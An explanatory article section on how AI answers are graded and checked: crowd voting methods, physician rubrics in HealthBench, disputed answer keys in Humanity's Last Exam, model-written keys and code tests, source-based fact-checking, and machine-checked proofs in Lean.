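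Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, give a worked example. Reno, in Nevada, lies west of Los Angeles, although most of Nevada is east of most of California. Suppose 30% of people know this and expect only 15% of others to say so. The remaining 70% get it wrong and expect 90% to agree with them, which leaves 10% for the correct answer. The average prediction for the correct answer is

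0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 10% = 11.5%

Its actual share is 30%, so the method chooses it.

The theory behind this involves two possible worlds. In one, Philadelphia is the capital and 90% of people would say yes; in the other it isn't, but 60% would still say yes. People know these rates but not which world they live in, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. In the real world 60% do, which is below the average prediction, so the method picks "no". Prelec and colleagues prove that with enough such ideal voters, the method always picks the answer best supported by the voters' evidence.

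A developer might hope to get the same result by giving confident raters more weight. Prelec and colleagues show why that can't always work, using two idealised questions that differ only in what people predict:

| | "Is Philadelphia the capital?" | "Is Columbia the capital?" |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
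| Average prediction for yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Columbia really is the capital of South Carolina, so the right answers differ. Since the votes and confidence are identical, no rule that uses only those can get both questions right.

In tests with 490 yes-or-no items, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals and 14% on general knowledge. It also beat a majority vote when dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were malignant. For the artworks, it in effect lowered the share of votes needed to classify a work as high-priced from 50% to about 25%.

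The surprisingly popular method has done less well at forecasting. Rutchick and colleagues had students predict 216 American football games. The majority got 53.9% right and the method got 51.4%. Among students who did well on a football quiz, the method got 60.2% right and the majority 59.0%, a difference of two or three games. For 110 election races, among people who did well on a politics quiz, the method got 82.7% right and the majority 79.6%. Among people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, the method got 71.8% right and the majority 77.3%.

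These margins are small, and nobody can know the result of a future game the way a pharmacist can know about cold remedies. Spotting a missing warning is more like naming state capitals, since some people know the answer and also know that others don't. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the method to rankings, and some raters judge chatbot answers by ranking them. Nobody seems to have published a test of the method on preference data.

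Panel size would be one difficulty, because the proof assumes a large crowd and expert panels often have three or five members. Suppose five raters say whether an answer leaves out anything important. Four say no and expect 90% of raters to agree. The fifth says yes and expects only 15% to agree. The average prediction for yes is 11%, but its actual share is 20%, so the method picks yes because of a single vote. If the fifth rater is a specialist, the method has correctly identified a missing fact. It would produce the same result for a crank who knows that few people share the belief. Asking the dissenter to name the missing point, so that someone can look it up, would help to tell the two apart.

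The method can't choose an answer that nobody gave, so it doesn't help when nobody on the panel knows the missing fact. All five then say the answer is complete, and if they expect 90% agreement, "complete" is more popular than predicted and the method selects it. The panel with the shared blind spot therefore stays below 80%.

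## Reference answers: HealthBench, exam answer keys and generated tests

A panel can use a specialist's knowledge only while the specialist is on it. A developer can instead ask the specialist to write that knowledge down once, as a reference answer, a rubric or an answer key. Cheaper raters or an LLM judge can then grade every later answer against it.

Suppose a pharmacist writes a rubric for the paracetamol question, with 8 points for the right daily maximum, 7 for the warning about cold remedies and 5 for what to do after an overdose. An answer that omits only the warning earns 13 points out of 20, or 65%. The rater doesn't need to know about the problem with cold remedies, because the rubric lists the warning. But if the pharmacist forgets that heavy drinkers may need a lower dose, no answer graded with the rubric will earn credit for mentioning it, and an answer can get full marks without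 it.

### LLM judges with a reference

A reference answer can help a language model judge other answers even when it contains nothing the model didn't know. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the MT-Bench test of chatbots, found that GPT-4 failed 70% of the time when judging a small set of mathematics comparisons. It could often solve the problem itself but still accepted a wrong solution it was given to judge. When it solved the problem first and used its own solution as the reference, the failure rate fell to 15%.

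A judge that can't solve a problem needs a reference answer from someone who can. Michael Krumdick and colleagues tested this in *No Free Labels* (2025), partly with business and finance questions. LLM judges were much less reliable on questions they couldn't answer themselves. A small model given a good human-written reference agreed with human experts more than a much stronger model given an AI-written one.

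How the judge uses the reference also matters. In the Composo team's work on clinical notes, a list of facts helped far more when the judge had to give a separate verdict on each fact. OpenAI's health tests work this way.

### Physicians against a physician-written rubric

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and that it contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 rubric criteria, roughly ten per conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades responses against these criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1's verdicts matched physicians' about as well as physicians' matched one another's. This agreement is reassuring about how GPT-4.1 applies the criteria,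 but it doesn't show whether a rubric lacks a criterion it should have.

OpenAI also had physicians answer the test questions, some unaided and some starting from AI answers that they could edit. The unaided physicians scored lowest. Physicians' edits raised the scores of answers from September 2024 models, but not of answers from the April 2025 models, o3 and GPT-4.1.

The models may have overtaken the physicians, though OpenAI cautioned that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions, so the task may favour the models.

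The editing results count somewhat against this second explanation. A physician who starts from a chatbot's answer already has the right format, and physicians' edits to the 2024 answers show that they could add things the rubrics rewarded. The 2025 answers probably already included most of what physicians would have added.

However, rubric scores reflect only some improvements. An answer may lose points if a physician cuts four reasonable sentences so that a frightened parent sees the instruction to call an ambulance, and it gains none for a sound warning that the rubric doesn't list. Physicians also wrote the criteria, so the profession as a whole knew the points that individual physicians left out. The fairest conclusion is that the models had overtaken individual physicians at including the listed points in a written reply, which is useful but narrower than medical judgement.

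### Specialists with unlimited time

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026, and it addresses some of these objections. It has 525 tasks from conversations between clinicians and AI models. One physician wrote each conversation and its rubric, and others checked them (OpenMFM, *HealthBench Professional*, 2026). For comparison, OpenAI gave each task to a physician in a relevant specialty, who had unlimited time and could use the internet but not AI.

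Long answers have more chances to meet a HealthBench criterion, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. An answer of 4,000 characters loses about 6 points out of 100. *InclusionMed* (2026), a medical benchmark that incorporates HealthBench, also notes that length can influence automated grading.

The overall scores below come from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, and the breakdown by task comes from OpenMFM. ChatGPT for Clinicians is a version of ChatGPT with clinical search and templates for routine documents.

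| Task | Specialists | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 42.7 | about 51 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
| Medical research | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |
| All tasks | 43.7 | 48.1 | 59.0 |

The largest lead is in documentation, but it is the least convincing evidence of better medical knowledge. On its own, GPT-5.4 scored only slightly above the specialists, and inside OpenAI's clinical product it scored 30 points higher. The underlying model was the same, so much of the gain probably came from producing the kind of document that scores well on the rubrics. The Decoder considers it unclear how much of the product's overall lead comes from the clinical set-up and how much from the way OpenAI built the test.

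Consultations are better evidence that the model has overtaken specialists. GPT-5.4 led by about eight points there without help from the product. OpenAI had also filled the test with hard cases, and about a third came from physicians looking for the models' weaknesses. This selection should lower the models' scores more than the specialists'. On ordinary tasks from routine use, ChatGPT for Clinicians outscored the specialists 69.0 to 55.7, but on difficult tasks from routine use the two were statistically tied.

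A specialist with unlimited time earned fewer than half the points, which is still odd. Either specialists leave out a lot that matters, or the rubrics include a lot that specialists consider unnecessary. Researchers could find out by showing specialists the criteria they missed and asking which they would now add. If the specialists accepted most of them, the rubrics would have caught real omissions.

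A rubric also gives a different result from an overall rating, because an answer can be safe and accurate and still omit much of what the rubric requires. Before the launch, doctors tried the product in 6,924 conversations, and OpenAI says 99.6% of the responses were rated safe and accurate. That figure isn't directly comparable with the benchmark score, because the benchmark's tasks were harder.

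### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

An exam answer key is a stricter kind of reference, with a single correct answer to each question. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 very hard questions from specialists, who also supplied the answers. An LLM judge marks the exam and is instructed to check whether each answer matches the key, not to attempt the problem. The judge can therefore mark a chemistry question that it could not answer. But if the key is wrong, the judge must mark a correct answer wrong, even when it could have answered the question correctly itself.

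Some of the answer keys are wrong, though there is no agreement on how many. FutureHouse, which builds AI systems that search scientific literature, checked the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam with one of these systems and human experts. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that the audit covered 321 questions without images. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

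Phan and colleagues give lower figures. In their own reviews, experts disputed 15.4% of answers across the exam and about 18% in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. When the team counted every question to which even one expert objected, the 18% rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result. Much of the difference therefore depends on how many objections it takes to call an answer wrong. Neither method establishes which answers are wrong, because a lone objector may be mistaken and so may published papers.

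Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified* (2026). They approved 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions make up nearly three quarters of the exam, but not all of their answers were wrong. Many revisions corrected only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, and an uncertain question may have needed expertise the team lacked.

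A better estimate comes from how the corrections changed scores. GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52% on text-only questions whose wording or answer the team had changed, and from 33% to 43% on all text-only questions. If its results on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the team changed about 26% of the text-only questions. The other models' scores give estimates between 24% and 29%. Some changes only fixed notation, so the share of wrong keys is probably lower.

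The corrections are not fully independent of the models. Zhai and colleagues had AI models attempt each question eight times, used the results to find suspicious keys, and had models propose corrections, though human experts made the final decisions. If the models share a mistake and the experts accept it, the new key will contain that mistake and the models' scores will rise anyway. Dentists and software reading the same X-ray can likewise agree because they make the same error.

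One correction shows how debatable an answer can be. In speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up language models, a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the target would accept the proposed words if the same model played both roles. The original answer was less than 100%, because graphics processors perform the two calculations slightly differently. The corrected answer is exactly 100%, which follows from the algorithm. An engineer who has seen lower rates on real hardware might still defend the original answer.

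### How wrong keys passed review

The exam's makers wanted questions that the best models couldn't answer, so they kept only those that the models of the time got wrong. This filter also lets through questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that specialists submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong keys. If models correctly answer 80% of the other 950 and those questions are removed, 190 sound questions remain. Nearly all 50 faulty ones also remain, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%. If the models could answer 95% of the sound questions, only about 48 of those would remain, and more than half of the exam's keys would be wrong. People therefore have to check the remaining questions more carefully as models improve.

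Human reviewers then checked the questions, but they didn't have to verify an answer fully if doing so would take more than five minutes. Five minutes is enough to see whether a question is clear and looks difficult, but seldom enough to check a specialist's answer to a question that few people can solve. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also points to these brief checks, and *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes FutureHouse as blaming the incentives behind the exam.

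Models can help find suspect answer keys. On the questions that Zhai's team changed, GPT-5.2 had often been confident in answers that were wrong according to the old keys. Its calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and correctness, fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. A developer with a limited budget could recheck the questions on which several models are confident in answers that differ from the key. This would miss any wrong key that matches the models' answers.

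Since the audits, FutureHouse has released a smaller vetted set of questions, and Phan and colleagues have set up HLE-Rolling, a version they intend to keep updating.

### Keys written by language models

Checking keys by hand is slow, so developers increasingly ask language models to write keys, rubrics and software tests. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, measure how well the models do it. Call the set of all answers that deserve to pass S*, and the set that a key actually accepts Ŝ. Two numbers describe the key:

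recall = (answers in both Ŝ and S*) / (answers in S*)

precision = (answers in both Ŝ and S*) / (answers in Ŝ)

If a question has ten correct answers and the key lists eight answers, six of them correct, the key's recall is 60% because it omits four of the ten correct answers. Its precision is 75% because two of the eight answers it accepts are wrong. The F1 score, which combines recall and precision, is 0.67.

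So that the task would not depend on knowledge, the researchers showed models 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either listed all the words that fit or judged the words one at a time. A short program determined the right answers, so the reference was complete.

| Model | F1 when listing | F1 when judging each word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.60 |
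| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.1, with reasoning | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no reasoning | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Step-by-step reasoning closed the gap for GPT-5.1 and nearly closed it for Opus, presumably because it let them test each word before answering. Writing the rule as a line of code also worked. Even the smallest Qwen model scored 0.999 that way, so it could express the rule correctly and failed only at producing the full list. Most answer keys can't be replaced by a line of code, because no short rule generates all the acceptable synonyms of a word or all the points a medical answer needs.

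### Reviewing a key for missing entries

A second model could review the key, but it can also have trouble noticing what is missing. Chen and colleagues took lists of synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They added two wrong words to some lists, deleted two right ones from others, and asked Qwen2.5 models to correct the lists. The models caught 71% to 86% of the wrong words, but the two smaller models restored only 10% to 15% of the deleted ones.

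The largest model restored 37.5%, but also proposed more than five unsupported words for every complete list. Some of those words may be synonyms that WordNet lacks. The physicians who checked AI-drafted messages caught the two kinds of error about equally often, so this imbalance may be more typical of models than of people.

The researchers then gave GPT-5.1 the easier task with 15 visible words. It caught 94% of the planted wrong entries and 64% of the omissions, but it also changed correct lists, removing entries from 64% of them and adding entries to 54%. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 30 points for wrong entries and 9 for omissions, and the 9-point difference could be due to chance. The subtraction may understate how well the model finds omissions, because finding a particular missing word is harder than adding any word. On the synonym lists, the subtraction gives a negative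 result.

If a reviewer mostly deletes entries from an answer key, each round of review raises the key's precision but leaves its recall unchanged. The researchers saw signs of this in a school-assessment system they ran, where models wrote the keys for fill-in-the-blank questions. Among the key errors the system's grader diagnosed, 316 were omissions and 33 were wrong entries. That ratio is only a rough guide, because on a second run the same grader repeated its failing verdicts on such questions 25% of the time.

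### Training on a faulty key

A key with gaps does more damage when a developer uses it as a training reward, because the model gets no reward for a correct answer that the key omits. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in the key. In one task, the model had to name a whole number that fitted a description, such as one between 20 and 80 that is divisible by 3 or 5. A Qwen model wrote keys for this task with a recall of 93%. Training on them raised accuracy from 88.8% to 95.3%, which was 1.9 points below the 97.2% reached with exact keys. The faulty keys led to lower accuracy than the exact keys in all six pairs of runs.

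In a synonym task, the written keys contained only 51% of the words in WordNet's lists. Training on the written keys gave a score of 72.6%, 18.5 points lower than the 91.1% from training on WordNet's lists. This difference is less reliable because WordNet was also used for the final marking, so a model trained on the written keys might lose marks for good synonyms that WordNet lacks.

Even so, the untrained model scored only 56.7%, so a poor key was much better than none for this small model. But a model with 72 billion parameters fell from 74.0% to 70.1% after training on the same keys, which a model a fifth of its size had written.

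Training did not measurably discourage correct answers that the key left out, although the researchers had expected it to. Such answers made up about 11% of the model's correct answers before training and 12% afterwards. Wrong entries in the key seem to have done more of the harm. After training on the written keys, 18% of rewarded answers were wrong by WordNet's standard, compared with 4% after training on WordNet's own lists. Training was short, and a longer run might still make the model stop giving the omitted answers.

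### Tests that reject correct programs

For computer code, the answer key is a set of tests, each of which gives a program an input and checks its output. The two simple tests that Wen and colleagues used as a reward accepted wrong programs. Tests written by language models tend instead to reject correct ones. Chen and colleagues had models write tests for 164 programming problems from their descriptions, then ran the tests on 1,560 programs known to be correct and 904 known to be wrong. The Qwen models' tests rejected at least 94% of the wrong programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones. Tests written by GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.8 without reasoning did little better, accepting 36% and 44% of the correct programs.

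When generated tests rejected correct programs, the usual cause was a miscalculated expected output. If a test's expected output is 10 and the right output is 9, every correct program fails. Of 164 sets of tests written by one Qwen model, 115 ran properly but rejected a correct reference program for such reasons. Other tests required things the description never mentioned, such as an error message for certain inputs.

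Reasoning helped less consistently here than with the word lists. On 80 of the problems, it raised the share of correct programs that Opus's tests accepted from 49% to 79%. The share that GPT-5.1's tests accepted fell from 39% to 32%, though that drop could be due to chance.

A simple remedy is to run each set of tests on one program known to be correct and discard the set if it rejects that program. For the Qwen models, this cut the share of correct programs that the tests rejected from 58–81% to 1–5%, but only 20–39% of the sets passed the check.

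The models had chosen good inputs but miscalculated the outputs, so the researchers could repair many of the other test sets by running the correct program and replacing each wrong expected output with the real one. With one Qwen model's tests, this raised the share of usable sets from 21% to 69%, and the repaired tests still caught about 95% of wrong programs. Both remedies worked less well on correct programs by other companies' models. The remaining tests rejected between 6% and 16% of these programs, perhaps because the tests were tailored to one programming style.

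The check works so well for code because a test with one wrong expected output usually rejects every correct program, so running one correct program exposes the error. Omissions from a list are harder to find. If a key contains seven of ten correct answers, a correct answer chosen at random will pass 70% of the time, and the omissions will go unnoticed. Three different correct answers chosen at random would reveal a gap about 71% of the time, but whoever supplies them must know answers that the key's author forgot.

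As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, a developer who needs tests for new software may not have the correct program that a benchmark provides, since writing that program may be the whole task. A few worked examples that a person has checked would still catch some bad tests, though fewer than a complete program would.

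## Checking answers against sources and formal proofs

An answer key is limited to what its author knew, but raters can check claims beyond their own knowledge by using a source. The AI system cites a passage for each claim, and the rater judges only whether the passage supports the claim. For example, a rater who knows nothing about paracetamol can compare the daily maximum in an answer with the one in the medicine's leaflet.

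### WebGPT and GopherCite

OpenAI tried this early on with WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, open pages, copy extracts and write an answer from them. In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), raters judged how trustworthy the references were, marked how well each claim was supported, and then chose the better of two answers. They did not have to research the facts themselves. Each comparison took about ten minutes.

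Raters preferred the best model's answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time. Other raters, who saw no citations, preferred the model's answers to the top-voted answers on a Reddit forum 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues expected that having raters judge whether sources supported the claims would also make them agree more often. Their raters agreed 73% of the time, almost exactly the rate among InstructGPT's training raters, who had no such references. This comparison shows no obvious gain, though it is weak because the tasks were different. The reward model was trained only on raters' overall choices, not on their marks for individual claims.

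DeepMind's GopherCite had to support each answer with a word-for-word quotation, and software prevented it from inventing one. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked raters whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to show that the answer was true. Answers passed both tests on 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that needed an explanation. When the system could decline the 30% of questions on which its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

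The researchers then tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, the set of questions built around misconceptions. Raters judged 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but when raters compared the same answers with a list of correct and incorrect ones, only 22% were both true and informative. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted an article about the company's slogan.

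TruthfulQA consists of trick questions, so the gap should be smaller elsewhere. But part of the cause applies to other questions too. Hardly anyone publishes a page explaining that energy drinks don't make people grow wings, so a system that must quote a source has none for the true answer.

Both systems are now outdated. Deep-research systems write long reports with citations, and in the test that Hwang and colleagues studied, an LLM judge checks those citations. The quality of such checks therefore depends on how well a language model can do the rater's job.

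### Building a test for AI fact-checkers

In October 2026 Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, published a Japanese dataset for measuring this. They built it in five steps:

1. They took 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media, such as whether it is free to call an ambulance, and collected two answers to each from a pool of eleven language models.
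2. A language model split the answers into single claims that make sense on their own, about eleven per answer. This produced 1,913 usable claims.
3. For each claim, a model wrote a search query. The researchers kept up to ten of the results, all from a fixed list of web domains belonging to bodies such as government departments, newspapers and listed companies. They excluded two fact-checking sites, which might have given away the verdict.
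4. Three professional raters worked through the pages separately. Each labelled the claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and recorded the link and the passage behind any verdict. They also marked whether the claim answered the question directly or only added detail.
5. The researchers combined the three labels into one.

In the last step, a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" overrides "not enough information", even if only one rater gave it. If some raters chose "supported" and others "refuted", the majority decides. These rules settled 98% of the claims, and two more people discussed the rest.

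If only one of the three raters finds the passage in the source, that is enough, because that rater can show it to anyone who doubts it.

The same rule also lets one rater's misreading override the other two raters' labels, and those two did not routinely review the passage in question first. If nothing on the pages settles a claim, and each of the three raters independently has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking that something does, about 14% of such claims will get at least one unfounded verdict.

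To check the labels, two more people relabelled 50 of the claims. All three labels matched on 47 claims (94%), which is compatible with a true rate of 83% to 99%. But these two people received the passage that the original rater had used, so they were testing whether that rater had read it correctly, not whether a different page contradicted it. The original raters also stopped as soon as they could decide, so they could easily have missed contrary evidence further down the list.

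All three raters saw the same search results, and 29% of the claims ended as "not enough information". If the deciding page was missing from those results, perhaps because the researchers had excluded PDFs, none of the raters could find it and the override rule couldn't help.

The researchers found a way around the Red Bull problem. If a claim says that something has not happened, and no page mentions it happening, raters mark the claim as supported. This is sensible when the search is good, but after a poor search, raters may mark a claim as supported only because the search missed the evidence against it.

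### How the fact-checkers did

Niwa and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and four small open models. Each score below is the mean of the F1 scores for the three labels, so a perfect score is 1.

| What the model saw besides the claim | Four open models | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.44–0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| The passage the rater quoted | 0.69–0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
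| A long extract from the same page | 0.57–0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Short extracts from up to ten pages | 0.46–0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The small models did nearly as well as the large ones when they were given the right passage, but fell behind when they had to find it among other pages. Even the last row overstates how well all six models would do in practice, because the researchers made sure that the extracts included the passage the rater had used, which a real search may not find.

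All six models were less accurate on claims that answered the question directly than on supplementary ones. Sonnet 5 got 67% of the direct claims right and 77% of the others. The gap was statistically clear for only three of the models, but it matters because supplementary claims outnumber direct ones by about five to two, so an average over all claims mostly reflects accuracy on the supplementary ones.

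The small models also did much worse when they saw the whole answer that a claim came from. One of them, LLM-jp-4, raised its share of "supported" verdicts from 54% to 93%, despite instructions to judge only the claim. Hosking's crowdworkers similarly let their first impression of the whole answer affect their other marks. Seeing the whole answer affected GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 much less.

Twenty-one percent of the claims that the evidence could settle were false. That figure is out of date because the answers came from older models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human checking cost $7.50 per claim, or about $86 per answer, which is far too expensive for the tens of thousands of comparisons used to train a reward model.

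### What a source check misses

A source check tests only the claims an answer makes, so it does not detect omissions. An answer that gives the right maximum dose of paracetamol but leaves out the warning about cold remedies passes, because every claim in it has a source. Scoring answers by the share of supported claims can reward such omissions. An answer with one well-sourced claim scores 100%, while an answer that makes all five necessary points but has one weak citation scores 80%. The Composo team deals with omissions in clinical notes by listing the necessary facts first, but the list has to come from a transcript or an expert.

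The source may also be wrong. Newsbomb's *Για πρώτη φορά, υπολογιστής εντοπίζει σφάλμα σε σημαντική μελέτη φυσικής*, a Greek news report, describes how Joseph Tooby-Smith of the University of Bath tried to put a widely cited 2006 physics paper into a form that a computer could check. He found a counterexample to the paper's theorem that a certain condition is sufficient for a stable solution. Before that, a careful rater would have marked a claim as supported if it quoted the theorem. Tooby-Smith fears that many physics papers contain similar errors but doesn't know how many.

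A source can be accurate and still give a selective picture of the evidence. Nakano and colleagues warned that their method rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if they don't represent the evidence fairly. Menick and colleagues give the example of citing a study without mentioning that several others failed to replicate it. A rater who knows only the quoted study would think the claim was well supported. Both teams suggested having a second system look for evidence against the claim, which would help if that evidence is on the web and the system can find it.

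Sources written by AI may not be independent of the answers they are used to check, a problem that also arose with the dental X-rays. If a chatbot makes a mistake and a similar model has written the same mistake into a web article, the article will seem to confirm the chatbot's answer. Niwa's list of approved domains covers publishers rather than individual pages, so a newspaper article drafted by a chatbot would pass. If AI use is as common on Mechanical Turk as the 2026 survey experiment suggested, even the data in a published survey of people may partly come from a language model.

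Finally, supported sentences can mislead when they appear together. "You can take two paracetamol tablets four times a day" and "You can take this cold remedy four times a day" may each match the instructions on the packet, but a reader who follows both could take an overdose if the remedy also contains paracetamol. Niwa's raters saw the whole answer but judged its claims one at a time, so a misleading combination of true claims would get full marks.

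### Proofs that a computer checks

Formal proof is the strictest version of this approach, because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of a passage. Someone rewrites a mathematical proof in a programming language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the ones before it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that proofs for human readers skip many obvious steps, while Lean requires all of them. Within a proof, at least, the kernel therefore catches missing steps as reliably as false statements.

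The largest test so far is the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, such as the 24 ways of turning a cube so that it looks the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians proved that their list of these blocks is complete, in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages. An earlier team took over six years to formalise only the first major step, according to Microsoft's *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim*. Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its staff, directing dozens of AI agents, had formalised the whole classification in 24 days. The result is about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

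The work exposed errors in experts' published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and conditions the author forgot to state. Another 34 were more serious departures from the published record, about one for every 440 pages.

The worst gap concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese report on the project, traces it to a false step in a proof that Walter published in 1986. The group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample to that step. Axiom's system worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon to prove a new theorem that fills the gap.

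The experts were right about the classification but wrong about one of the steps leading to it. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker (2026) are studying the part that trust and consensus played in this project. The false step stood for 40 years, perhaps because few specialists read that page closely once the result was in print, so its survival doesn't prove that they shared a blind spot.

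### What people still have to judge

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement matches what they meant. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines a prime as any odd number. The proof is then one line long, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept this proof even though it doesn't prove anything about primes.

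An OpenAI model proved that Yang–Mills theory, the equations behind three of the four known forces, is mathematically sound, and five physicists reviewed the result. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked whether the Lean version matched the problem, and that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. This division of labour let them leave the logic to the computer and use their expertise to check the meaning. However, if all five had overlooked the same flaw in a definition, Lean's kernel would not have detected it.

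For a famous theorem, software can do part of this job too. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, a program confirmed that its statement matched the one already in Lean's standard library, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*. This check requires an existing statement that people trust. Reviewers also have to look at the axioms, as Rute (2025) pointed out in a discussion among Lean users, because an author can add one that assumes what is in doubt.

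The kernel can also have faults. Mereja reports that a bug in the summer of 2026 briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. A second version is therefore a more independent check than another dentist reading the same X-ray, which makes its agreement more useful.

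A growing range of questions can be checked this way. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* reports that the company has since formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, which filled a large gap in algebraic geometry. Engineers verify chip designs in a similar way, and French researchers have found bugs in software that calculates family benefits. In each case, someone has already written exact rules. Physics has far less formal material to build on, and Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Newsbomb's source that it would ideally need a million lines.

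Most questions people ask a chatbot have no exact rules behind them. For example, two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day add up to 4 grams, the usual adult maximum, and a cold remedy that adds 500 mg each time brings the total to 6 grams. The proof assistant Lean can prove that 6 is more than 4, but the amount of paracetamol in the remedy has to come from its packet, and somebody has to think to ask about cold remedies.
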